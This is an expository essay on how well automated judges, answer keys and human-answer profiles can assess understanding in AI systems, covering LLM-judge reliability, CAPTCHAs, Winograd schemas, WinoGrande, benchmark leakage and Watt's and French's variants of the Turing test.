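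One remedy is for the judge to write its own answer first and use that as the reference. Lin and colleagues found that this raised the partial correlations by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 then exceeded 0.5. On the exam questions, the method improved grading only for judges that could solve more than about half of them. Because the method makes a model's judging more like its solving, any mistake in the judge's answer becomes part of the reference, and the judge will accept the same mistake from the tested system.

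### Judges of late 2026

These judges are all old by now, but *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (November 2026) tested a much stronger one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The questions asked for numerical answers about perovskites, a family of crystals used in solar cells, and the true labels came from computation. Opus 5.5 gave the right verdict on 99.4% of answers (kappa 0.98) when it had a reference answer, and on 84.9% (kappa 0.56) when it didn't.

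The 84.9% accuracy makes the judge look better than it was, because only about a fifth of the answers were correct. Opus 5.5 passed 11% of the wrong answers and failed 31% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers, about 205 would be correct, and it would pass 142 of those along with 88 wrong ones, so 38% of its passes would be mistakes. Its estimate of the overall success rate was still close to the truth (23% against about 20%), since most of the two kinds of error cancelled out. The judge was therefore usable for estimating the average but not reliable for identifying which answers showed understanding.

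The new figures are higher than the old ones mainly where the judge has a reference answer. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on trivia questions with short reference answers, and the best reached 0.88 on a measure similar to kappa. Opus 5.5 reached 0.98 with a reference on a more technical subject, and 0.56 without one. The 0.56 is above GPT-4o's figures in the table, though the questions were too different for a close comparison. Small models still judge badly without a reference. Qwen3-14B gave the right verdict on only 55% of the perovskite answers, and its kappa of 0.09 is barely better than chance.

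Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found a similar dependence in three languages. Without a reference answer, the judges tended to give credit for incorrect answers. Adding one changed as many as 85% of a judge's verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts generally agreed with those of human graders.

### Why an unsure judge often passes

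Leniency is a serious fault in a judge meant to detect a lack of understanding, because a lenient judge tends to pass wrong answers that it can't assess. In a simple model by Thakur and colleagues, a judge reaches the right verdict with probability P and otherwise guesses, passing the answer with probability L (for leniency). It therefore passes a share (1 − P) × L of wrong answers and fails a share (1 − P) × (1 − L) of correct ones.

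Thakur and colleagues estimated P at 0.66 and L at 0.99 for Llama-2 70B, which means it would pass 34% of wrong answers and fail almost no correct ones. For GPT-4 Turbo they estimated 0.87 and 0.69, which means it would pass 9% of wrong answers and fail 4% of correct ones. L was above 0.5 for seven of the eight judges with published estimates. However, the model is only a rough fit. When they counted errors directly, the judges that agreed best with people made more false alarms than misses.

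These judges all had reference answers. Lin and colleagues measured the bias of judges without them, by comparing the share of answers each judge passed with the share that were correct. The share passed was too high by an average of 11 to 22 percentage points, depending on the judge. The excess was 1 to 7 points on school maths but 23 to 36 points on writing, where human preferences determined which answers counted as correct.

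A likely explanation is that judges mark an answer wrong only when they notice a mistake in it. A judge that doesn't know how to account for a lease will notice nothing wrong with Abigail's $3,000. If finding no mistake counts as a pass, a judge that knows less will pass more answers. A judge could avoid this by saying it can't tell, but many prompts allow only "correct" or "incorrect".

Vague answers benefit most from this kind of judging. Thakur and colleagues sorted wrong answers by type and found that GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of those that named a wrong person but only 34% of those that were incomplete. One incomplete answer, to a question about the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey, gave "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their numerals. The missing numerals hardly matter, but an incomplete explanation of why ice floats may leave out the only part that would show understanding.

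Some judges are too strict. Opus 5.5 failed correct answers about perovskites at almost three times the rate at which it passed wrong ones. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge that had the official answers to legal questions failed correct answers in 10.8% of all its verdicts and passed wrong ones in 0.9%. Developers therefore can't correct for leniency just by subtracting a few points. They need to measure how each judge errs on each kind of question.

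### Fluent nonsense

A judge that can't assess the content of an answer may rely on its style instead. This problem predates LLM judges. The American testing company ETS helps score essays with e-rater, a statistical classifier that relies on features such as grammar, vocabulary and organisation. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, worked with students to build BABEL, a program that generates grammatical essays with impressive vocabulary and no meaning. E-rater gave such essays high marks.

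ETS responded with a detector, which Cahill, Chodorow and Flor described in 2018. It learned to tell BABEL essays from real ones so that ETS could flag them. This is a sensible defence against one known generator, but it recognises how BABEL writes and doesn't enable e-rater to follow an argument. Nonsense from another source might still get through.

Language models pick up far more from a text than e-rater does, but they can make a similar mistake. In 2023 Herrera-Berg and colleagues asked several models to rate how profound various sentences were, including pseudo-profound ones, which string grand words together without saying anything definite. The models' ratings correlated with people's, but all the models except one rated the pseudo-profound sentences as more profound than people did. Giving the models a few rated examples brought their ratings closer to people's, while asking them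 to reason step by step did not. These were early models, and the result may not hold for current ones. Some LLM judges have also given high marks to answers with no real content.

Judges seem to rely more on surface features in areas where they are weaker. *BabelJudge* (2026, unrelated to Perelman's program) tested the small model Qwen2.5-7B as a judge in four languages. In Swahili, its verdicts were consistent only 48% of the time when the two responses were swapped, so its choice depended more on order than on quality. In Hindi, padding fooled it about three times as often as in English. The model probably saw much less Hindi and Swahili than English in training, which would explain both results, though the benchmark can't confirm this.

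### Errors that no reader could see

Judges miss some errors for reasons unrelated to a lack of understanding. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that had to answer from three passages it had retrieved. A user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages didn't include the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found no error in three attempts. The answer is cautious and well written, and an expert builder would have no reason to object to it either. Once the judge saw the passages, it pointed out that the first one gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

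Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger set of claims with three judges, the most expensive of which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Paying for a better model made little difference, because the missing facts were about one particular document and general knowledge could not supply them.

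A low score in the other studies may show that the judge lacks understanding, or only that the developer gave it too little information. Lack of understanding is the more plausible explanation in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, because a competent accountant could work out Abigail's expense from the question alone. When a judge assesses claims about a text, the test is fair only if the judge can see the text.

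### When LLM judges agree with experts

Strong LLM judges agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat, a result that *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) attributes to Zheng and colleagues. This is the best-known result in favour of LLM judges and made them popular, but preference is a weak measure of understanding. People and LLM judges may prefer the more fluent of two answers for the same reasons, and both may overlook the same error.

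Expert graders provide a harder comparison. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 business problems from 47 professionals, such as a staffing decision in Germany that requires consulting the works council. Six leading models answered them, averaging about 7,500 words per answer. Two experts graded each response, which took more than 4,000 hours in all. Another model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, then graded the same responses with the help of a checklist of 5 to 10 requirements that the experts had written for each problem.

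DeepSeek put the six models in the same overall order as the experts did, and it agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other. Kendall's tau measures this agreement. It is 1 when two graders rank the responses identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. For the rankings derived from rubric scores, tau averaged 0.35 between two experts, which means that they put about 67% of pairs of responses in the same order if there are no ties. It was 0.48 (74%) between DeepSeek and a single expert, and 0.54 (77%) between DeepSeek and the experts' average.

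Arnal and colleagues regard DeepSeek's high correlation with the experts as an artefact of its more extreme scores. It gave the best model 4.54 out of 5 where the experts gave 4.14, and the worst 2.72 where the experts gave 3.04. This explanation is incomplete, because stretching a scale can't by itself change a ranking. A related worry is that a judge that always ranked the six models in their overall order, without reading any responses, would also agree with individual experts better than chance. Experts vary in their tastes, and a grader with no tastes of its own can be closer to all of them than they are to one another. Agreement of this kind shows that the judge can tell good models from bad ones, but it is weaker evidence that the judge can tell whether a given response shows understanding.

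In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai examiners gave the same exam essay 1, 7 and 8, while three LLM judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The LLM judges were close to the examiners' average of 5.3. But the examiner who gave a 1 objected that the candidate had left out the decisive provision and never explained its good-faith exception. GPT-5.4 Pro flagged the missing provision but still described the reasoning as sound. The examiners disagreed about whether the candidate understood the law, and a score near their average doesn't show whether the candidate did.

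In other cases the LLM judges differed from the experts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The models did well enough on the multiple-choice part, but none passed the written part, which requires analysing a case. The LLM judge's assessments of the written part often differed from those of the official committee. Karp and colleagues describe their judge as comparing answers with a reference, so it had more help than an unaided reader. Stronger models have appeared since, and the result is weak evidence of how they would do.

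### Why grading can be easier than answering

An unaided judge has one advantage over the system it grades, which is that it can see an answer. A model that would never have thought of spreading Abigail's payments over two years may recognise that the idea is right when it reads it, much as people recognise a name they couldn't recall. If the answer sets out its steps, the judge can check the arithmetic line by line. It can also fail a long answer after finding a single mistake, whereas the tested system had to get every step right. Proofs show that, for some kinds of problem, checking an answer takes less work than finding one.

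How much this helps depends on where the mistake is. If the tested system had written that half of $21,000 is $11,500, a judge ignorant of accounting could have caught the error. The $3,000 answer follows correctly from a wrong idea of what an expense is, so it contains no such error. Mistakes like this most clearly reveal a lack of understanding, and a judge that shares the wrong idea will miss them.

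## Marking against answers prepared by people

In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, giving even weak LLM judges an expert's answer made them much more accurate. A marking script has only the expert's answers. Suppose a physicist writes 40 four-option questions about floating and sinking and lists the correct letters in a key. Those 40 letters are the only information about physics in the script, which counts how many of a student's answers match them.

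The script can still detect a student who understands nothing, because someone who guesses will get about 10 questions right and has about one chance in 1,700 of reaching 20.

The marking relies on the physicist's understanding, which she used to choose the questions as well as to write the key. She left out any question that a student could answer by reciting a memorised sentence about lattices. She also needed evidence that students can't answer the questions correctly without understanding, which she might have got by trying them on students she had taught for a year. This evidence is the hardest part to supply, as two well-known tests show.

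### A program that sets tests it can't pass

In November 1999 the website Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote programs that voted thousands of times, and students at MIT soon did the same. Each school finished with more than 21,000 votes, and no other reached 1,000. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), in *CAPTCHA*, use this story to explain why websites need to tell people from programs. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In Turing's game the judge is a person, but here it is a program, and a very simple one:

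1. It picks a word at random and draws it as an image.
2. It distorts the image at random.
3. It shows the result and asks the visitor to type the word.
4. It compares the reply with the word it stored in the first step.

The program can't read the distorted word in its own picture, so a second copy given only the image would fail the test. The first copy doesn't need to read the image because it stored the answer before distorting the word. Computers can easily distort a picture of a word, but in 2003 they had difficulty recovering the word from it.

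Von Ahn and colleagues define a CAPTCHA as a test that at least a share α of people can pass with a probability above β, and that no program can pass with a probability above η without solving a hard problem in AI. The gap between β and η can be small, because the test can be repeated. If people pass 90% of the time and the best program 10%, a website that requires two passes out of three will admit 97% of people and 3% of programs.

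The "public" in CAPTCHA means that an attacker may know everything about the test except the random choices it makes each time. Von Ahn and colleagues contrast this with a test that takes some paragraphs from a secret book, generates others by machine, and requires the test-taker to judge whether a paragraph makes sense. Like an exam, such a test might work until its contents leaked. Anyone with the book could then pass without being able to tell sense from nonsense.

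Von Ahn and colleagues admit that nobody can prove a CAPTCHA will defeat every program, because they regard the human brain as a program that passes it. They call a problem hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that a solution would be hard to find. The evidence that programs can't pass a CAPTCHA therefore goes out of date as programs improve.

### CAPTCHAs in 2025 and 2026

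Distorted text no longer keeps programs out. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA, and four passed the text version every time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90% across all ten.

Most of the other kinds are puzzles in which the visitor drags, matches or rearranges things on the screen. Machines could not solve these reliably until later. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested people and the best models of the time on 20 kinds of modern puzzle. People solved 93.3%, and every model solved far fewer. By February 2026 that gap had closed on some puzzles. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models solved one called Bingo 80% to 90% of the time and always solved one that asks the visitor to select an animal.

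Liu and colleagues then designed 27 new kinds of puzzle. For 25 of them, a script generates each puzzle together with its solution, as in 2003. People solved 98.8% of the new puzzles, and the best model, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%. Part of this gap comes from how they chose the puzzles. They kept a kind only if, in trials, people solved it more than 90% of the time and the model Gemini 3 Flash solved it less than 30% of the time, which made low scores more likely for similar models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also released stronger models since.

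The failures often had little to do with understanding the puzzle. In one jigsaw, the model looked at the right part of the page but clicked "Submit" without dragging a piece, so the failure doesn't show whether it could tell where the pieces went. On a subset of the puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0%, 1.5% or 4.4% depending on the software that connected it to the browser.

Song and colleagues changed the marking instead. In a stricter version of eight of their puzzles, the script accepts a correct answer only if the record of clicks and drags fits the way the puzzle should be solved. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 24%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 45%. The stricter marking makes sense for a website that wants to keep programs out, but it is a doubtful test of understanding, since a system could reason soundly to the right answer and still move the mouse in the wrong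 way.

Some simple puzzles still stop strong models. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a Claude model so capable that Anthropic restricts access to it. When asked to pick the shape that didn't match the others, the model went over the same images repeatedly until the puzzle expired. The script that checks the answers records only that the visitor failed. That is enough for screening visitors to a website, but judging understanding also requires knowing why they failed.

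### Winograd schemas

A CAPTCHA requires a way to generate problems together with their answers. Nobody found a good way to do this for common sense, so people wrote the questions by hand. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large." The task is to say what "it" refers to. Here "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes it refer to the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example.

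*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains why these questions seemed to require understanding. The two sentences in each pair have the same grammar, so grammar doesn't settle the answer. A reader apparently has to know that one thing fits inside another only if it is smaller. Simple rules also fail, because any rule that ignores the changed word gives the same answer to both sentences and gets one of them wrong. A program that always chose the nearest noun would get exactly half right, the same as guessing.

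Levesque added rules to exclude subtler tricks. One excludes a pair about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since only the women can be pregnant and only the pills can be carcinogenic. Another excludes a schema about a racing car that zooms past a school bus because it is going so "fast", since the words "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. Good schemas were therefore slow to write, and Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the collection, produced about three an hour.

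The standard set has only 273 sentences, but that is more than enough to separate people from weak programs. Kocijan and colleagues consider a program that gets 50 out of 100. If its true accuracy were 95%, about the human level, the chance of a score that low would be less than one in 10^36.

In a contest in 2016, the best of six programs got 58% on 60 similar questions. Three years later the best score was just short of the human range:

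| System | Score on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|
| Language models with no practice on such questions (2018) | 64% |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 71% |
| BERT, after practice on about 1,900 similar questions (2019) | 72% |
| RoBERTa, after the same practice (2019) | 83% |
| RoBERTa, after practice on about 40,000 similar questions (2019) | 90% |
| People | 92% to 97% |

The program behind the first of these scores uses a language model, which assigns a probability to any piece of text. The program replaces "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and picks the version with the higher probability. Later systems also learned from thousands of solved examples.

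Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in a 2011 email that people would find clever techniques for this one kind of problem without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis, now agree.

Some of the sentences did contain shortcuts. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a program can answer from word frequencies. Other researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273. These can't explain the 90%, because a program that solved all 37 and guessed the rest would get about 57%.

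A later experiment looked for shortcuts that human readers might have missed. According to Ananya's *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Yanai Elazar and colleagues altered the sentences until they made no sense and people couldn't be expected to answer. RoBERTa still chose the answer marked correct at least 60% of the time. If it guessed whenever it had no clue, it got at least a fifth of the answers from clues unrelated to meaning. That is enough to make the 90% misleading, but it doesn't explain most of the improvement since 2016.

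### WinoGrande

The 90% score came from a project that tested whether such scores were real. For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) paid members of the public to write 77,000 new questions and had others check them, which left 53,000. They then used a program to remove questions that could be answered using shortcuts.

They first trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, which they then discarded, and used it to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers. They trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on a different random sample of 10,000 questions, to predict the correct option from those numbers. A question became a candidate for removal if at least three quarters of the classifiers that hadn't trained on it got it right. They removed up to 500 candidates at a time and repeated the process until too few candidates remained, which left 12,282 questions.

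One of the rejected questions describes a monkey that loves to play with balls and ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting. "Loves" and "exciting" are both positive, so a program can match the two words without understanding the sentence. The question looks fine on its own, but when many question writers unknowingly use the same pattern, a program can learn it.

On the filtered test, people scored 94.0% and RoBERTa scored 79.1%, down from 90.1% on the original schemas. Sakaguchi and colleagues concluded that the older tests probably overestimated the common sense of machines. But the filter removed questions that were easy to answer from RoBERTa's own numbers, regardless of why they were easy. If RoBERTa had some real common sense, the filter would have removed questions that drew on it too. The filter therefore partly caused the lower score, much as with Liu and colleagues' puzzles.

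A footnote also makes the 79.1% look less impressive. When RoBERTa was trained only on the 9,248 filtered training questions, it did no better than chance on the test. When it was trained on about 10,000 questions from the full training set, most of which the filter had rejected, it scored 75%. It may have learned something general from the easy questions, or it may have learned shortcuts that still worked on the filtered test.

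### Shortcuts and leaked questions

The script that marked these tests made no errors, and the doubts are all about validity. A test named after common sense may measure something narrower, since a couple of hundred questions about pronouns cover only a small part of what people mean by the term. Even within that part, a system without the ability can match the answer key by using a shortcut or by having seen the questions in training.

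In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded WinoGrande's 1,267 public development questions so that the blank came at the end, leaving the meaning unchanged. A person who understood an original question should also understand the new version. All ten of the main models they tested scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower on the new versions.

The paper's clearest evidence of a shortcut comes from Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public. A search of that text found none of the questions, so Pythia is unlikely to have memorised them. The smallest Pythia model got 54% of the original questions right and the largest 63%. On the reworded questions all the models stayed at 52% or 53%, hardly better than guessing, so whatever the larger models had learned worked only with the original questions.

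The original Winograd schemas are a better case of leaked questions, because people have quoted them online for years. RedPajama, a public copy of the kind of text used to train Meta's model LLaMA 1, contains 58% of them. Gevers and colleagues reworded 100 of the schemas, along with 100 questions from the part of WinoGrande whose answers have never been published. Averaged over the four sizes of LLaMA 1, the score fell from 89% to 64% on the schemas and from 76% to 64% on the WinoGrande questions. So after rewording, the model did no better on the schemas than on the WinoGrande questions.

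The extra fall of 13 points is a rough estimate of how much the leak raised the score, because the samples are small and the older schemas may also contain more shortcuts. A leak doesn't always matter. RedPajama also contains 22 of WinoGrande's public questions, and LLaMA 1 did not do significantly better on those than on the others.

These models are all old, and stronger ones may cope better with rewording. But leaks are harder to study in newer models, because most developers don't publish their training text. According to Ananya, OpenAI did acknowledge that GPT-4's training data included parts of two well-known tests. Examiners can protect a test by keeping it secret. Davis, for example, has never published a set of 60 schemas he wrote in 2015. If examiners know how, they can also generate new questions every time, as a CAPTCHA does.

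### When a low score misleads

A system can understand a subject and still give answers that don't match the key. Von Ahn and colleagues note that colour-blind people may fail a CAPTCHA that relies on telling colours apart. The script can't distinguish these people from programs, although nobody would conclude that they lack intelligence.

A system can also lose marks because of format. A script that checks for the letter B may give no marks to a system that writes out the correct option in full. Ananya mentions a study of 11 language models in which changing only the order of the options on a multiple-choice test affected the scores.

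Even Gevers and colleagues' result may be partly due to the format of the questions. With the original questions, the scoring program fills the blank with each option and compares the probabilities of the words that follow, such as "is too large". In the reworded questions nothing follows the blank, so the program compares the probabilities of the options themselves. A common word such as "suitcase" may then score higher than a rarer one such as "trophy", whatever the sentence means. Gevers and colleagues think the new method measures the ability better, but they accept that the change of method could explain the fall in scores. If so, the reworded test may underestimate the models while the original overestimates them.

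Finally, the questions or the key may contain errors. Gevers and colleagues found that 82 of the 1,267 questions, or 6.5%, broke the test's rules or had other faults such as bad grammar. Suppose 5% of the answers in a two-option key are wrong. A system that gets every question right will score 95%, and one that gets 90% right will score about 86%. A system that scores 100% has reproduced the examiner's mistakes, which suggests it has seen the key.

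### Who notices when a test stops working

A marking script counts matches just as accurately after a test has leaked as before. Its output would not have shown that a score of 90% on the Winograd schemas in 2019 was weaker evidence of understanding than their designers had expected. A judge without understanding can therefore keep applying a test reliably long after the test has stopped measuring understanding.

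People noticed the problem with the schemas, partly by reading the sentences and asking how a program might cheat, and they had to do so again with WinoGrande. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*, the best programs scored close to 90% on it within about two years. But the filter had often removed one sentence of a pair and left the other, which undid the protection the pairs were meant to give. When researchers used only complete pairs and required both answers to be right, the programs did much worse than people. Marking by pairs is stricter because a rule that ignores the changed word gets half of the single sentences right but none of the pairs.

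Programs can help find flawed test questions. Sakaguchi and colleagues' filter needed no common sense to find patterns that the people who wrote the questions had missed. If a very simple program can answer a question, the question probably doesn't require understanding.

Another check is to hide the part of the question that a reader would need. Sakaguchi and colleagues showed RoBERTa only the few words around the blank, such as "because the ___ is too large", without the mentions of the trophy and the suitcase. It scored 50%, the same as guessing, so those words alone did not reveal the answer. If it had scored 70%, a script could have flagged the problem. But someone first had to decide which words a reader needs, which requires understanding the question.

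## Comparing answers with a record of human answers

Writing an answer key requires someone who knows which answers are correct. But people also give similar answers to some questions that have no correct answer. Most people would say, for example, that fresh bread smells nicer than a wet towel. A program with a record of such answers can measure how far a tested system's answers differ from them, even if the program has never smelled anything. In 1996 this possibility became central to a debate about whether a judge must have a mind to recognise a mind in something else.

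### Watt's inverted Turing test

In Turing's game, a person tries to tell a machine from another person. In *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* (1996), the cognitive scientist Stuart Watt proposed giving the interrogator's job to a machine, which passes if it judges as people do. This judge has to recognise any machine that a human interrogator would recognise, but it also has to be fooled by any machine good enough to pass the ordinary Turing test. Because some machines fool people, a judge that caught every machine would fail.

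Watt based the test on naive psychology, the natural human habit of attributing minds to others and predicting their behavior from guesses about those minds. An interrogator's verdict depends on this habit as well as on the machine's answers, and people attribute minds to almost anything. Watt (1998) even suggests in *Seeing things as people* that intelligence may belong jointly to a system and its observer. A machine with humanlike intelligence should have the same habit, and making it the judge tests directly whether it does.

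Watt expected the test to be hard. A program can easily fail to distinguish people from machines by guessing, but he thought it would need all the background knowledge and skill that the ordinary Turing test requires to succeed and fail in the same cases as people. This is close to Plato's view that only a doctor can recognise a doctor.

Watt also noticed that a judge could cheat if the human witness were its identical twin, by asking about eye colour and recognising the right answer without any insight into minds. A machine that has to identify a copy of itself has the same unfair advantage. He wanted to rule out such pairings, but they are common in recent experiments.

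### A mindless program with a list of answers

Robert French, another cognitive scientist, replied in 1996 that a simple program with no mind could pass Watt's test by using what he called subcognitive questions, which ask about associations that people form without noticing. He had devised these questions for a different purpose. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) accepted that any machine that passed Turing's test would be intelligent, but he thought that only something that had lived a human life could pass, because an interrogator could always ask subcognitive questions.

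One of them asks how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a new computer company. French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, calls it a ghastly name for a company but a pretty good one for air-filled bags that people tie to their feet to walk across swamps. No reference book contains these answers, because he invented the word. The method has four steps:

1. Someone writes a long list of such questions, with a scale from 1 to 10 for the answers.
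2. They put the list to a large random sample of the population that the human witness comes from. The recorded answers form a profile.
3. The judge asks both witnesses every question on the list.
4. The judge calculates how far each witness's answers are from the profile, and declares the nearer witness human.

Suppose that people's average ratings are 2 for "Flugblogs" as a name for a company, 7 for "Flugblogs" as a name for swamp bags, and 8 for dry leaves as a hiding place. One witness answers 3, 6 and 9, and the other answers 6, 5 and 3. Adding up the squared differences from the averages gives 3 for the first witness and 45 for the second. A program can do this arithmetic and pick the right witness without understanding the questions.

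With only three questions, the program would often choose wrongly, because people also differ from the average. Suppose individual ratings typically vary by 2 points around the average, and the machine's ratings vary just as much but are also a point too high or too low on every question. The program would then identify the person about 71% of the time with 25 questions, 87% with 100, and 99% with 400. So French has good reason to say that a long enough list will expose a machine whose associations differ even slightly from ours.

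Unusual people would also score badly on the same calculation. French imagines someone born with eyes on his knees, whose answers about long trousers and falling off bicycles would be odd. He accepts that many intelligent people from other cultures, or with disabilities, would also fail. He compares the Turing test to a test of strength that requires lifting a 5,000-pound rock. Anyone who lifted it would be strong, but failing to lift it would not show that someone is weak.

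The method has another weakness if the profile consists only of averages. A machine that had obtained these averages could give the average answer to every question and match the profile more closely than any real person, since real people have their own tastes. A better judge would also check whether the answers varied as much as a person's do. But a machine that knew the full range of answers could imitate that variation too, so the test depends on keeping the profile secret.

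Some of French's questions ask the witness to try something. One tells the witness to press the palms together, fold down the two middle fingers until their knuckles touch, and then move the other fingers apart one pair at a time. The ring fingers won't separate. A person finds this out in a few seconds. A machine without hands would have to work it out from anatomy, though a language model might have read the answer in French's article.

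French's program is a strong objection to Watt's claim that a judge needs human knowledge and skill to match people's verdicts. The program gets its knowledge from the people in the sample, much as a marking script relies on the physicist who wrote the key. It is less clear whether the program would strictly pass Watt's test, because the judge must also be fooled whenever people are, and a long list of questions might expose machines that fool ordinary interrogators. French could answer that a well-prepared interrogator would use the list too. The result would then depend on which interrogators set the standard.

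### Other replies to Watt

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that the inverted test is redundant, because an interrogator in the ordinary test can already show the machine two conversations and ask which involved a person. Watt concedes that this is probably true in principle, but he thinks the inverted test is still useful in practice because human interrogators are so ready to see minds that they don't question a machine critically.

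Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes objected to all tests of this kind. They had already questioned why anyone would build a machine that passes for human when there are plenty of people. They wanted AI researchers to study particular abilities instead, such as vision or making analogies. Their objection also matters for judging understanding, because a system could get much better at physics without becoming any harder to distinguish from a person.

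The sociologist Harry Collins proposed a different test, in which the candidates correct short passages of text. People constantly repair other people's flawed speech and writing, and they do the same for machines, which makes machines seem more competent than they are. Collins (1997), in *The editing test for the deep problem of AI*, argues that computers can't make such repairs themselves because they don't learn from social surroundings as people do. In a sentence such as "I wrote 'seperate' and my teacher marked it wrong", a good editor leaves the misspelling alone, because correcting it would make the sentence absurd. This method tests understanding more directly than French's list does, but the judge has to recognise a good correction. Language models now edit such text routinely, so the test would no longer separate them from people as sharply as Collins expected.

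### Can a program learn the answers from text?

French's method works only while machines answer subcognitive questions differently from people. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) tried to show that a program without a body could answer them as people do by counting words on the web, using a search engine that covered about 350 million English pages.

French had asked how good the name "Flugly" would be for a glamorous actress, for an accountant in a film with the comedian W.C. Fields, and for a teddy bear. "Flugly" was too rare to search for, so Turney counted words that began with "Flu". Among pages that contained both "actress" and "glamorous", he found the share on which such a word appeared within ten words of "actress". He did the same for the accountant and the bear, with "movie" and "teddy" as the extra words. He then stretched the three shares over the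 scale, so that the lowest became 1 and the highest became 10:

| Flugly as a name for | Pages with a match | All pages searched | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| a glamorous actress | 1 | 12,216 | 1 |
| an accountant in a film | 4 | 21,682 | 2 |
| a teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 10 |

French had predicted this order. The program also rated coconut shells higher as musical instruments than radios, and radios higher than banana peels. Turney reports that an informal survey found the answers human-like.

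The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Any three shares would have produced a 1 and a 10, and a random order would have matched French's one time in six. The only match for the actress was a page about a milk advertising campaign, where "actress" happened to appear near "Fluid". When Turney asked about smells, the program gave a wet bath towel a 5, its default when it found neither "nice" nor "bad" near the phrase. He accepts that a large survey of human ratings would have been more persuasive. But he only needed to show that such answers are possible without a body, and people's writing does record many of their associations.

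In *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, French and Labiouse (2001) tried Turney's program on new questions and compared one set of its answers with those of 26 students, who rated how well various words described lawyers. The students gave their highest ratings to "slimeballs", "bastards", "dogs" and "sharks". The program gave its lowest ratings to "slimeballs" and "bastards", and rated "kangaroos" about as apt as "bastards".

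They then had the program rate ten men's names and ten women's names as names for a father and as names for a mother. It chose John as the best name for either parent, and its two sets of ratings correlated at 0.99. The program had no way to use the fact that mothers are women. The words "father" and "mother" tend to appear near each other, so a name found near one is usually found near the other.

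French and Labiouse also argue that a program could answer some questions as people do and still be exposed. The interrogator could run it on her list beforehand, drop every question it answered that way, and use any that remained to expose it. As with WinoGrande's filter, though, the final list exaggerates the difference between the program and people. The list may also not expose a program she hasn't tried.

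A current language model wouldn't recommend John as a name for a mother, although it also learned mostly from text. Current models therefore support Turney's general claim better than his own program did. They may still differ from people on some subcognitive questions, and French's method needs only a set of such questions.

### Language models as interrogators

A language model has learned from a great deal of human writing, so it might recognise a human witness without a prepared profile. Early models were bad at this. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) took 500 transcripts from an earlier Turing test, half of them with human witnesses, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether each witness was a person. The original interrogators had been right 64.8% of the time. GPT-4 was right 36.4% of the time and GPT-3.5 31.4%, although both always identified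 ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s, as a machine.

The models were right less often than coin flips would have been, so they must have detected a real difference and misread it. GPT-4 judged the best AI witness, which also ran on GPT-4, to be human in 70.9% of cases, but judged real people to be human in only 34.8%. Reversing all of GPT-4's verdicts would have made them right 63.6% of the time, almost as often as those of the original interrogators. But nobody could have known to reverse them without some transcripts in which the witness was already known to be a human or an AI.

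The original interrogators had the advantage of choosing their questions. When Rathi and colleagues gave the same transcripts to 109 students, the students were right only 48.6% of the time, and they too judged the best AI witness to be human more often than they did real people. GPT-4 improved to 58% when it judged 50 transcripts in a row and could see its earlier verdicts, although nobody had told it which were correct. With only 50 transcripts, 58% doesn't show that GPT-4 did better than guessing.

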